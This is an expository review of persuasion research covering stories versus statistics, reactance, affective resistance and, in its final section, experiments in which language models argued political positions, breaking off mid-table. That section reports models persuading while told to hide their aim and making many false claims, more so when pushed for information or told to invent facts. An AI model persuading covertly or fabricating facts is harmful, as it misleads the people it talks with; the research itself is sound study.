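A parent who reads the letter on Monday may not phone the clinic until Thursday. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested how beliefs change over time.

In one experiment, participants were told that three imaginary products had each received reviews, and were asked to guess the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. They had no reason at first to lean either way, so the starting point was 50%. For one product they then saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they read a detailed account of a single review. In one of these, a customer named Justin eats at a sushi restaurant where the fish looks stale, the rolls fall apart and the waiter is rude. For the third product they got no further information. Participants guessed immediately and again the next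 day, with money at stake both times. The final sample included 985 people.

| | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief straight away | 18.3 points | 20.6 points |
| Average shift still present a day later | 12.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Participants who recalled the type of information and whether it was positive or negative | 61% | 27% |

The statistics swayed people slightly more than the stories at first. In the journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the effect of the statistics had faded by 73% by the next day, and that of the stories by 32%. Only 7% of participants could recall the exact statistic.

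Graeber and colleagues explain why stories stay persuasive longer than statistics by interference, in which similar memories make a particular one harder to recall. "4 of 13" is easy to confuse with other fractions, whereas few things resemble the story of Justin's sushi. The gap widened when participants had to keep track of more products, and stories faded faster when they resembled one another. Asking people to imagine a typical review while they read a statistic made its effect last longer, even though the review was made up. Among people who remembered what kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed, stories had virtually no advantage.

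Feeling seems to account for only part of the story's advantage in recall. Among participants who read stories with neutral details, such as food that was neither good nor bad, 49% recalled the type and direction of the information, compared with 61% for stories whose details matched the review and 27% for statistics. About two thirds of the advantage therefore remained after the researchers removed most of the feeling, which suggests that stories are memorable largely because they are concrete and distinctive.

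The study used imaginary products and tested memory after only a day, so the result may not hold for real products or over a month. People might also remember a figure about their own child better than one about a restaurant. Still, the result gives persuaders a reason to consider timing. *Stories, statistics, and memory (2023)*, a policy brief on the same research, recommends statistics when the audience will act soon and stories when it will act later.

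A story can also keep influencing people after they learn that it is irrelevant. In experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people judged imaginary companies after seeing one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a story that elaborated on it. They then learned that some of the verdicts were about a different company and were therefore irrelevant. These verdicts should not have affected their beliefs, but still shifted them by about 1 percentage point when shown alone and 4.2 points when shown with a story. The difference persisted in a version where people knew that the story was irrelevant before they read it. About a third of the effect appeared among people who said that the story hadn't influenced them.

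Here emotion, or at least a clear positive or negative slant, did matter, because the extra shift disappeared when the stories were neutral. So a story may need little emotion to be remembered, but some emotion to keep influencing people who know they should ignore it. The shift was small, at 3 or 4 points, and nobody cared about the companies.

### Respect from a political opponent

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) found across 15 studies that people respected opponents more when the opponents based their views on personal experience than when they cited facts. The studies used surveys on several political topics, face-to-face conversations about guns, YouTube comments on videos about abortion, and 137 interview transcripts from Fox News and CNN. People who disagree about gun laws or abortion often expect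 facts to earn them a hearing, which the researchers argue is a mistake.

Personal experiences worked best when they were relevant to the issue and involved harm. If someone supports gun ownership because a burglar once attacked them at home, almost anyone can recognise that reason as rational, including people who favour strict gun control. An opponent's statistics are easier to dismiss because each side suspects the other of choosing them selectively, whereas people are reluctant to tell a stranger that the burglary didn't happen.

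But these studies mainly measured respect, such as whether people saw their opponent as rational and worth talking to, rather than whether they moved towards the opponent's position. Someone can think better of the gun owner and still vote as before. Respect may make later persuasion easier, but that would need to be tested separately.

Campaigners have used a similar approach to try to win votes. *Timmerman Report's scientists love data and data reveal most people prefer anecdotes (2021)* describes how Republican Voters Against Trump asked disaffected Republicans to film themselves explaining why they opposed Trump in the 2020 election, and promoted the best videos. The speakers were fellow Republicans, so the audience was hearing from its own side, unlike the participants in Kubin and colleagues' conversations. If such a video changed a vote, the speaker's party might have mattered as much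 as the story.

### When a story feels corny

Transportation theory explains why people may not argue with a story, but they can still find it corny or inauthentic and reject it without disputing its content. Appel calls this affective resistance. It differs from reactance because a viewer who rolls their eyes at a sentimental advertisement may not feel pushed.

Appel tested the idea in two preregistered experiments with German-speaking participants. In the first, 259 people watched one of four real commercials for an Audi or an iPad. The plain Audi commercial shows the car driving through a desert. In the story version, a sulky toddler refuses to say "auto", the German word for car, but happily says "Audi" when one appears. The plain iPad commercial shows hands using the device. In the story version, two quarrelling sisters use an iPad to make a film in memory of their grandmother, and their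 grandfather weeps when he watches it.

Viewers rated how corny, silly, oversentimental and genuine the commercials were. On a seven-point scale of affective resistance, Audi's story commercial scored 3.87 and its plain one 2.88. For the iPad, the scores were 3.42 and 2.80. Yet viewers liked the story commercials about as much as the plain ones and were about as willing to share them.

Appel's explanation is that the stories had two opposite effects. They raised resistance by roughly 0.8 points on average, and each extra point of resistance went with roughly 0.8 points less liking for the advertisement, which together imply a loss of about two thirds of a point. But the statistical model estimates that viewers would have liked the story commercials more than the plain ones if they had found both equally corny.

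| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Effect through resistance | Remaining effect of the story | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the advertisement | −0.67 | +0.61 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to share it online | −0.60 | +0.91 | +0.31 |

Neither net effect differed reliably from zero. If something similar happens with health messages, an average close to zero, like Xu's, could hide a real benefit that is lost when stories are corny. This is speculation, but if it is true, persuaders who write well could still benefit from using stories.

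The model assumes that corniness caused the dislike. Appel randomly assigned the commercials but could only measure the resistance, and people who disliked an advertisement for some other reason may have called it corny afterwards. In that case, the estimates of the loss and the hidden benefit would be too large by the same amount, because the two have to add up to the same net effect.

The second experiment varied what viewers read before watching a commercial. All 218 participants saw a long commercial that told a story. It was either for the insurer MetLife, about a father hiding his unemployment from his daughter, or for the fast-food chain Jollibee, about a boy who courts a girl with hamburgers. One group first read an interview in which a supposed PR manager said he meant to manipulate viewers by stirring strong emotions and linking them to the brand. The other group read an interview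 with a supposed director who wanted to move the audience.

The warning raised affective resistance from 3.86 to 4.34 (d = 0.34) and lowered transportation from 5.17 to 4.66 (d = 0.36). It had no detectable effect on counter-arguing. Liking for the advertisement fell by 0.39 points, from 5.23 to 4.84. In the model, weaker transportation accounts for 0.27 points of that fall and stronger resistance for 0.15, which together slightly exceed the total and leave almost nothing for other causes to explain. Attitudes to the brand and willingness to share the video also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Intention to buy barely moved, from 3.66 to 3.63.

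This partly supports Green and Brock. Even people who had just read about an attempt to manipulate them did not argue with the story much more than others did. But they became less absorbed in it and found it cornier, so people can resist a story without arguing against it.

### How a true story can mislead about frequency

A story can be accurate in every detail and still mislead readers about how often such things happen. Suppose a vaccine causes a serious reaction in one child in 100,000, and a country vaccinates a million children. About ten will have the reaction. Newspapers will be keen to print their parents' true and frightening stories, while the parents of the other 999,990 or so children will have nothing to report.

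A reader might think there is a 90% chance that the rate of the reaction is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. If they then read about one child who had the reaction, how much the story should change their estimate depends on how it reached them.

If they had picked one vaccinated child at random and that child had had the reaction, they would have strong evidence for the higher rate, because this result is ten times as likely at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100,000. The odds of the higher rate would rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

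But the newspaper didn't pick a child at random. It looked for a case among a million children. Even at the lower rate, the chance that at least one case exists is

1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%,

and at the higher rate it is practically 100%. The newspaper could therefore have found its story at either rate, and the reader should still put the chance of the higher rate at about 10%. A reader who treats the story as a random draw will raise their average estimate from 1.9 reactions per 100,000 children to about 5.7, three times as many, on the strength of a report that is entirely true. It would help them to know how many such cases there were, but that is a statistic.

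The same reasoning applies to Leo, whose nine days in hospital show that measles can be serious, but not how often it puts children in hospital. Supporters of vaccination may overlook this because any mistaken conclusion parents draw from his story is likely to favour vaccination.

Some evidence suggests that stories affect judgements of frequency. Across Green and Brock's first three experiments, students who were more absorbed in the story of Katie's murder gave higher estimates of how often stabbings happen. People who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more absorbing, but in a small follow-up study, students' beliefs weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became.

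Memory could make the problem worse, because a reader who sees the rate and the story together may remember mostly the story a day later. In their policy brief, Graeber and colleagues give the example of news outlets that reported individual cases of fraud in the 2020 American presidential election, although such cases were rare.

The economists advise supporting statistics with anecdotes that are consistent with them, so that what people remember doesn't mislead them. For the vaccine, that might mean a story about a child who had a sore arm and went back to playgroup the next day, which is typical but would make the letter less interesting. Putting the figures next to a more dramatic story would also be honest, but it could make the appeal less effective. Rokia's story raised 40% less money when Small and colleagues added statistics to it, although Maier and colleagues found no such drop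 using imaginary donations.

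## The view that audiences notice the tactic and resist

Donors who had just read an explanation of the identifiable victim effect gave about half as much to Rokia, the girl in the appeal, as donors who saw the same photograph without the explanation. According to the second view of emotional appeals, an appeal loses force in a similar way whenever the audience recognises what the persuader is doing.

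Researchers often run together two kinds of resistance. A parent may read about Leo and think, "They picked a toddler to get to me." Or the parent may read "You must book the appointment today" and think, "Don't tell me what to do." Someone who spots a tactic can stay quite calm about it. Someone who feels pushed may be furious, even with a health authority whose motives they don't doubt. (Affective resistance, the feeling that a story is corny, needs neither reaction.)

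### How content turns into a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what audiences know about persuaders. People learn what advertisers and salespeople want and how they try to get it, then use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller.

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, give the example of advertisers using babies and puppies to appeal to emotions, a tactic many people know about. Once a viewer recognises the puppy as a device, it undergoes what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning, and the viewer treats it as a sign of what the advertiser is trying to do rather than as part of the content. Similarly, a parent can stop treating Leo's nine days in hospital as information about measles and start treating them as information about the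 health authority, without finding anything wrong with the story.

People can recognise a tactic without thinking it unfair. The marketing researcher Margaret Campbell studied when they judge it unfair in 1995, using advertisements designed to grab attention. Campbell called this judgement an inference of manipulative intent, and argued that consumers make it by comparing what they and the advertiser each put into an advertisement and get out of it. An advertisement that holds people's attention with something unrelated to the product takes their time and gives them little in return. Consumers who inferred manipulative intent also thought less of the brand. If Campbell is right, featuring a sick child should seem less manipulative in a letter about measles than in one about savings accounts, because the child's illness gives parents information about measles.

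Labels on sponsored posts come close to a direct test of the change of meaning, since the content can stay the same while the reader learns that it is advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosure increased persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered credibility and attitudes toward the brand. However, readers also learn from a label that somebody paid for the praise, which is a good reason to trust it less, so they may have been correcting for a biased source rather than objecting to a tactic.

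Noticing a tactic doesn't always hurt the persuader. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, reports that most studies link persuasion knowledge to less favourable evaluations, but that findings vary considerably. Some variation is to be expected. A parent who realises that a health authority named the medical sources in its letter to win trust may sensibly trust it more. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, think researchers have been better at demonstrating effects, mostly in traditional advertising, than at explaining them. Without a better explanation, it is hard to predict which emotional appeals an audience will treat as tactics.

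Audiences can also see tactics that aren't there. In *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) report five studies in which people with a stronger drive to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't. People with a greater ability to make sense of things held more accurate beliefs. So an audience could blame a health authority for choosing a photograph calculatedly when a staff member had just used the first one they found.

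### How pressure provokes reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) sets out its four parts in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. People believe they are free to do certain things. Something then makes one of those freedoms harder to exercise. This arouses reactance, a motivation to get the freedom back, and people then act on that motivation.

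The theory implies that people can feel a freedom is threatened only if they think they have it. Parents who have never regarded vaccination as optional should therefore react less strongly to "you must" than parents who see it as their decision. The reaction should also be stronger when the freedom matters more to them. Because people are reacting to the pressure, even good advice can provoke them. Fransen and colleagues note that people often perceive a threat to their freedom even when the message is in their interest or agrees with what they already believe.

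A parent can restore the lost freedom directly, by refusing the vaccine, or indirectly, for example by thinking worse of the health authority, denying that measles is much of a problem, or growing fonder of other parents who refuse. A survey that covers only vaccination would miss most of these responses.

Some people are more prone to reactance than others. Researchers usually measure this with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which includes statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." High scorers perceive more threat in persuasive messages and resist them more. Several studies have found more reactance in younger people than in older ones.

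Fransen and colleagues treat a threat to freedom and a concern about deception as separate motives for resisting. They suggest that people who worry about deception will mainly contest the message's content, source or tactics, while any motive for resisting may lead people to avoid the message altogether. These proposals come from a review, not an experiment. In practice, dropping "you must" might placate a parent who feels pushed but do nothing for one who thinks the authority is using Leo.

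### A measure that mixes the two

Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly, which left researchers free to blame it whenever a campaign failed. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, to find out what reactance consists of. They compared four possibilities: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, both acting separately, and a single blend of the two. The blend fitted the data best, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. A later meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people supported this model.

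In Dillard and Shen's method, participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they were thinking as they read it. Trained coders then count the critical thoughts. But people can be annoyed by a message because of its grammar or its font, so researchers also ask whether it threatened their freedom. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, print the usual four statements. Participants say how far they agree that the message

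- "threatened my freedom to choose"
- "tried to make a decision for me"
- "tried to pressure me"
- "tried to manipulate me".

The last statement is about manipulation, and a reader can agree with it without feeling any loss of freedom. Suppose parents find Leo's story manipulative but don't feel ordered around. If their agreement with the last statement rises by one point on a five-point scale and their other answers don't change, their average "threat to freedom" score still rises by a quarter of a point. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the parents felt their freedom was threatened.

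People tend to answer the items alike, which is why researchers feel justified in averaging them. Perhaps readers don't separate pressure from manipulation as neatly as the theories do. Or most messages in these experiments may have been both pushy and manipulative, so readers rarely had a reason to answer the items differently. Reporting the manipulation item separately would help settle this.

### How much persuasion a command costs

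In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), Zixi Li and Jingyuan Shi pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Messages with more freedom-threatening language provoked more anger (r = .21) and more critical thoughts (r = .17). Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23), and so were people with more critical thoughts (r = −.18).

Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough idea of how much persuasion a command loses by making people angry:

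.21 × (−.23) ≈ −.05.

That equals a d of about −0.10. If we randomly paired readers of the forceful version with readers of the mild one, the mild version's reader would be more persuaded in about 53 of 100 pairs. The same calculation for critical thoughts gives −.03. The people who get angry tend to be the same people who argue back, so adding the two effects would count some of the loss twice. The joint figure is probably between −.05 and −.08. For comparison, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the choices message writers face typically make a difference of about .10.

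This estimate assumes, among other things, that anger makes people less persuaded. Experimenters assigned the commands at random but only measured the anger, and a smoker may get angry because he or she already disagrees with the message. To the extent that this happens, −.23 overstates the harm that anger does, and the true loss is smaller than estimated.

Another assumption is that the two averages describe the same people. They come from different sets of results, 28 for the link between commands and anger and 42 for the link between anger and persuasion. If commands angered only half of all readers, and anger affected only the other half's judgement, both averages could be the same, yet the command would not reduce persuasion. If the same half got angry and let it affect their judgement, the effect on persuasion would be about −.10, twice the simple estimate.

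The product also covers only the effect that occurs through anger. A command has advantages too. Reynolds-Tylus points out that people are more likely to understand an explicit message. Someone who reads "You must book the appointment today" knows what to do, and that clarity could offset some of the loss.

*Ditch the directives*, a summary of the research by Li and Shi's own institution, Hong Kong Baptist University, goes further and describes forceful language as driving people to do the exact opposite of what the speaker asks. The correlations don't establish this, because they compare forceful messages with milder ones rather than with no message. The summary also reports that reactance was stronger for text-only messages than for richer media such as video, and stronger for habits than for one-off actions. On these findings, a letter asking for a single appointment would provoke more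 reactance because it is text-only, but less because it asks for a one-off action.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 people. The results varied a good deal between studies but broadly fit the theory that threatening language makes people feel their freedom is at risk, which arouses reactance and so reduces persuasion. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, which agrees with Li and Shi. However, the two teams searched much the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments.

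Ma and colleagues also classified the wording that experimenters used to threaten freedom, such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and outright statements that the reader has no choice. Messages with more of these features didn't reliably provoke a stronger reaction. Most experiments combined several of them, so it remains unclear which ones cause the reaction.

### Feeling without commands

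The main gap in this research for understanding emotional appeals is that the experiments mostly vary commands. A typical one compares "you must" with "consider", and neither version needs to be emotional. The evidence is therefore relevant to the command in the guilt letter but offers little insight into the reproach, and the r of .21 does not measure how much people resent attempts to manipulate their feelings.

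Loss framing is a better test because it adds some unpleasant feeling without adding a command. Li and Shi found that loss and gain frames aroused practically the same anger (r = −.03) and critical thoughts (r = −.01). Each figure comes from only six comparisons, and loss frames raise negative feeling only slightly, so a stronger emotion might still provoke reactance. Individual studies also conflict. Three studies of organ donation appeals found less reactance to gain frames, but in another experiment on the same topic, the gain frame seemed the greater threat to freedom.

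Other emotional messages have produced no simple pattern either. Reynolds-Tylus cites work in which fear appeals led to more reactance. But in two studies of advertisements against smoking and drunk driving, people who felt more empathy while watching perceived less threat to their freedom and showed less reactance. The researchers didn't assign empathy at random, and people who already agreed with the advertisements may have felt it more easily. Still, different feelings probably have different effects. Anger is part of reactance by definition, and it is hard to resent an advertisement while sympathizing with someone in it.

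Emotion may also make people angrier at being told what to do. Two experiments on drunk driving and smoking advertisements, published in 2015, varied how dramatic and exciting the advertisements were and how controlling their language was. Viewers thought the dramatic advertisements were most effective when the language was mild, but when the language was controlling, the dramatic ones made people angriest. So a frightening letter might work well unless it tells readers "you must". However, the experiments measured anger but not counter-arguing, and they relied on viewers' judgments of how effective the advertisements were.

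### Angry faces on climate posters

Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, tested emotion more directly by changing the picture in a message but not the words. Their German-language posters urged people to cut carbon emissions from travel. One pair showed the same man looking either angry or happy. Another showed a person either from below, so that they loomed over the viewer, or at eye level. The third showed a train in green countryside, either alone or beside a picture of cars belching smoke, with a tick on the train and a cross on the cars.

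The first experiment, in 2021, had 240 participants in Switzerland, all clearly on the political left or right. Each saw all six posters. The second, in 2024, had 259 German-speaking participants and used two examples of every kind of poster. Each participant saw only one side of each comparison, so that they would be less likely to guess what the researchers wanted.

| Change to the picture | Rise in felt threat, 2021 | Rise in felt threat, 2024 |
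|---|---|---|
| Angry face, compared with happy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| View from below, compared with eye level | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Contrasting pictures, compared with one | 0.77 | 0.45 |

In both experiments, people who felt more threatened showed more reactance, and people who showed more reactance thought the poster less effective. In the first experiment, conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by about 0.74 points on a five-point scale, whichever poster they saw. That gap was larger than the increase in threat from the angry face, which was no greater for conservatives than for liberals.

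This is useful evidence that an emotional display can arouse reactance when the wording stays the same. But the man is expressing anger, which is different from evoking emotion in the audience. The comparison was also with a happy face rather than a neutral one, so it is impossible to tell whether the anger raised the threat or the smile lowered it. In 2021 the tick and cross raised the threat more than the angry face did, so a picture can seem pushy without much emotion.

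The measures also limit what can be concluded. The first experiment used three of the four items for threat to freedom and left out the only one that mentions freedom. A third of the score therefore came from whether the poster "tried to manipulate me", so viewers may have been reacting to an obvious tactic as much as to pressure. The outcome was people's ratings of how persuasive, convincing and effective the poster was. The title uses the word "backfires", but neither experiment had a group that saw no poster, so they can't show whether seeing a poster was worse than seeing none.

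In about 35% of the 1,440 responses in the first experiment, people reported neither threat nor reactance. Bünzli and colleagues find it remarkable that a single still image provoked one or both in the rest, but a campaigner could equally be reassured by the 35%.

### Wording that gives the choice back

If people resist because they feel they have lost a choice, reminding them that they still have it may reduce their resistance. Experimenters have tried ending messages with lines such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus reviews three tests. Students who read such an ending on a message about exercise felt less threat to their freedom than those who read a neutral one. In a study of recycling, the ending helped when the message was forceful but made no difference when it was mild. In radio advertisements for organ donation, the ending had no detectable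 effect, but it was under ten words long, compared with more than fifty in the other research, and listeners could easily have missed it.

Another approach is to offer a real choice between actions. In an experiment on skin cancer, students felt less threatened by a message that recommended sunscreen or protective clothing than by one that recommended a single precaution, and the difference was larger when the language was controlling. In a later experiment, some participants read that they had to do all five things on a list of ways to save energy or water, and others read that they could pick whichever suited them. The second group felt less threatened, though perhaps only because they were asked to do less. A measles letter can't offer an alternative to the vaccine, but it can offer a choice of clinics and days.

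Writers can also soften the recommendation itself, with words such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Adolescents who saw an indirect message against smoking said they were less inclined to smoke than those who saw an explicit one. But a very soft message can leave people unsure what to do. A parent who reads that they might perhaps consider the vaccine may conclude that it isn't urgent.

Some remedies have fared less well. Warning people that a message might annoy them reduced reactance in one study, but a follow-up did not replicate the result. Another experiment by the same group suggested that the warning works only when the message uses little threatening language, which is when a writer needs it least. In *Mitigating the Perception of Threat to Freedom through Abstraction and Distance*, restrictive messages seemed less threatening when people thought about them more abstractly or felt further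 removed from them. That experiment divided 155 people among 12 conditions, or about 13 in each. This remedy would also be hard to combine with a concrete story like Leo's.

One experiment on diabetes education used material that was close to a guilt appeal. Some readers saw material about how their choices affected other people, including a question about what their children or grandchildren might learn from watching them eat. They felt less threat to their freedom than readers whose material focused on the consequences for themselves. This is a single study, and a question is gentler than an accusation, but the result suggests that mentioning harm to others doesn't have to make people feel pressured.

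None of this helps much once someone has spotted a tactic. A parent who already thinks the health authority is playing on their feelings could see "the choice is yours" as another tactic.

Stories might avoid both problems, since they can hide the intent to persuade and usually contain no commands. In one experiment, students who watched a drama about teenage pregnancy noticed less persuasive intent than students who watched a factual programme. Students who noticed more persuasive intent showed more reactance, and those with more reactance were less inclined towards safer sex, both straight away and two weeks later. A study of diabetes leaflets also found that readers responded to stories with less anger and counter-arguing.

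Hachaturyan and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a much larger trial, with 4,013 people in Britain. Their animated story about sugar features a widow and her daughter, whose father died of complications from diabetes. Reactance to it averaged 1.99 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.76 for an animated video about sunscreen and 1.56 for one about earthquakes. No group received the advice on sugar without the story, so the trial doesn't show whether the story worked better or worse than plain advice would have. Reactance was low in every group, and viewers of the sugar story still largely agreed with its recommendations, at about 4.2 out of 5.

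The researchers had hoped that viewers would find a child narrator too harmless to resent. They had the same story told by the daughter, the mother and the family doctor, and found no reliable difference in reactance between the daughter (1.99) and the doctor (1.95). Viewers did rate the daughter as less qualified than the doctor (3.06 against 3.56).

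## The view that facts do most of the persuading: evidence from language models

A health authority worried about seeming pushy or manipulative could send parents only the statistics, without Leo's story, the fear or the reproach. According to the third view of emotional appeals, the message would lose little of its persuasiveness, because people change their minds mostly in response to the information in a message.

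This view is hard to test with human writers. Gifted storytellers are seldom gifted explainers too, so an experiment that compares letters from the two also compares the writers' talents. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, avoid this problem because researchers can have one model argue for the same position with thousands of people, randomly varying only its instructions on how to persuade. Researchers also get a transcript of every conversation, so they can count the claims the model made.

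Telling a model to use a different strategy may still change other features of its text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which asking models for different persuasive styles produced texts of very different lengths, so a model told to use facts may simply write more.

### Eight ways to argue the same case

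The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political positions. One position was that the country should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The 19 models ranged from small versions of Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

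Participants rated their support for a position on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unpolitical, such as dogs or phones. The researchers told the persuading models not to reveal their aim, and gave each conversation one of eight prompts, or sets of instructions. The basic prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible. The others added a strategy:

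- Information: lead with evidence that the person is unlikely to know.
- Storytelling: tell a sympathetic story about someone, with emotional details.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the person's own moral values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- Norms: point out that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
- Debate: use rhetorical techniques from debates in the British parliament.
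- Mix: choose freely among all of these.

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points compared with the control group, and the basic prompt by 8.34. The table shows how each strategy compared with the basic prompt and how many checkable factual claims the models made in the third experiment.

| Prompt | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments | Difference in third experiment | Claims per conversation in third experiment |
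|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 points | +2.81 points | 21.8 |
| Mix | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models prompted to use storytelling moved people by about 8.3 points on average, as much as models given a basic prompt that let them argue in any way. Based on the figures that Hackenburg and colleagues report, the true difference between the two prompts is probably no more than half a point in either direction.

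Moral reframing and deep canvassing still persuaded people, but reliably less than the basic prompt did. The format may have hurt deep canvassing. The model had to ask open questions and reflect the answers back before it offered any evidence, and conversations averaged only seven turns, which gave it less time than a canvasser has on a doorstep.

These results count against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people dismiss facts that threaten their side and that persuaders should therefore appeal to identity or values. In the average conversation, people who had started out disagreeing with the model moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. (People who disagree also have more room to move.)

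### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking to the number of checkable claims each prompt produced. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims across more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more (r = .77), and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. But with only eight prompts, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .09 to .99.

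The norms prompt fits this explanation badly. In the third experiment, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Perhaps the subject of the claims matters. "Most parents in your town vaccinate" is as checkable as "two doses prevent 97 of every 100 cases", but it isn't about whether the vaccine works.

Adding more claims also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the third experiment, the information prompt added about 17.5 claims to each conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have increased persuasion by 5.2 points, but the increase was 2.8.

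In the second experiment, the researchers trained another model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. With the Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues take the two increases as further evidence that information drives persuasion. By their estimate of 0.30 points per claim, however, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The chosen replies must have been better in some other way too, and more emotional wording is one possibility.

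Many of the claims were false. The fact-checking model rated 81% of them as more accurate than not overall, but that share fell when the researchers asked for information, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3.

The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models asked for many facts may run out of accurate ones. Still, participants had no easy way to tell which claims were true, so the results support a version of the third view in which apparent facts persuade. Across the prompts, how much participants felt they had learned correlated with persuasion (r = .90) at least as strongly as the number of claims did.

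### What happens without facts

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the third view another way, by forbidding a model to use facts and evidence in some of its conversations with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The model was less persuasive in those conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally. If a parent asks how dangerous measles is and the model can't give a figure, it will sound evasive, and the parent may distrust it for that reason.

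AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an analysis from an American think tank, takes findings like these as a challenge to campaigns that rely on fear, anger and hope. According to the analysis, the most persuasive chatbots were calm and evidence-oriented, but they also acknowledged people's concerns and appealed to shared values. Someone who acknowledges a worried parent's concerns is responding to the parent's feelings, even if they cite a statistic next. So this evidence supports using a calm tone rather than an alarming one more clearly than it supports using facts instead of appeals to feeling.

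Studies of emotional wording in AI-written messages also support this view. Marusich and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who studied policy messages, and Simchon and colleagues (2024) as showing that messages prompted to be emotional appear less persuasive than those prompted to be logical. But Chen, Kalla and Le note that both teams used models based on GPT-3, which dates from 2020. An old model may have written clumsy emotional appeals, and clumsiness probably weakens an emotional appeal more than a list of reasons.

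Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) also found language models more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result against experts. Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested that models might surpass even elite persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. That is plausible, but models also write fluently and don't get impatient, and these comparisons with humans don't show which advantage mattered.

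The same uncertainty affects a well-known study of conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues (2024). *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as finding that conversations with a model reduced belief in such theories and that the effect persisted. This counts against the view that facts don't change committed believers' minds. But GPT-4 tailored its replies to each person, so the believers received unusual individual attention as well as counter-evidence, and the drop in belief alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

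### Newer models don't all gain from facts

Chen, Kalla and Le gave Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt to newer models and got a different result. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants and covered whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some models received the information prompt, and others received a plain instruction to persuade.

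The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people taking its side, compared with a control group.

| Model | Experiment | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Grok 4 | August | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 20.3 | 17.4 |
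| Grok 4 | November | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | November | 11.0 | 20.4 |

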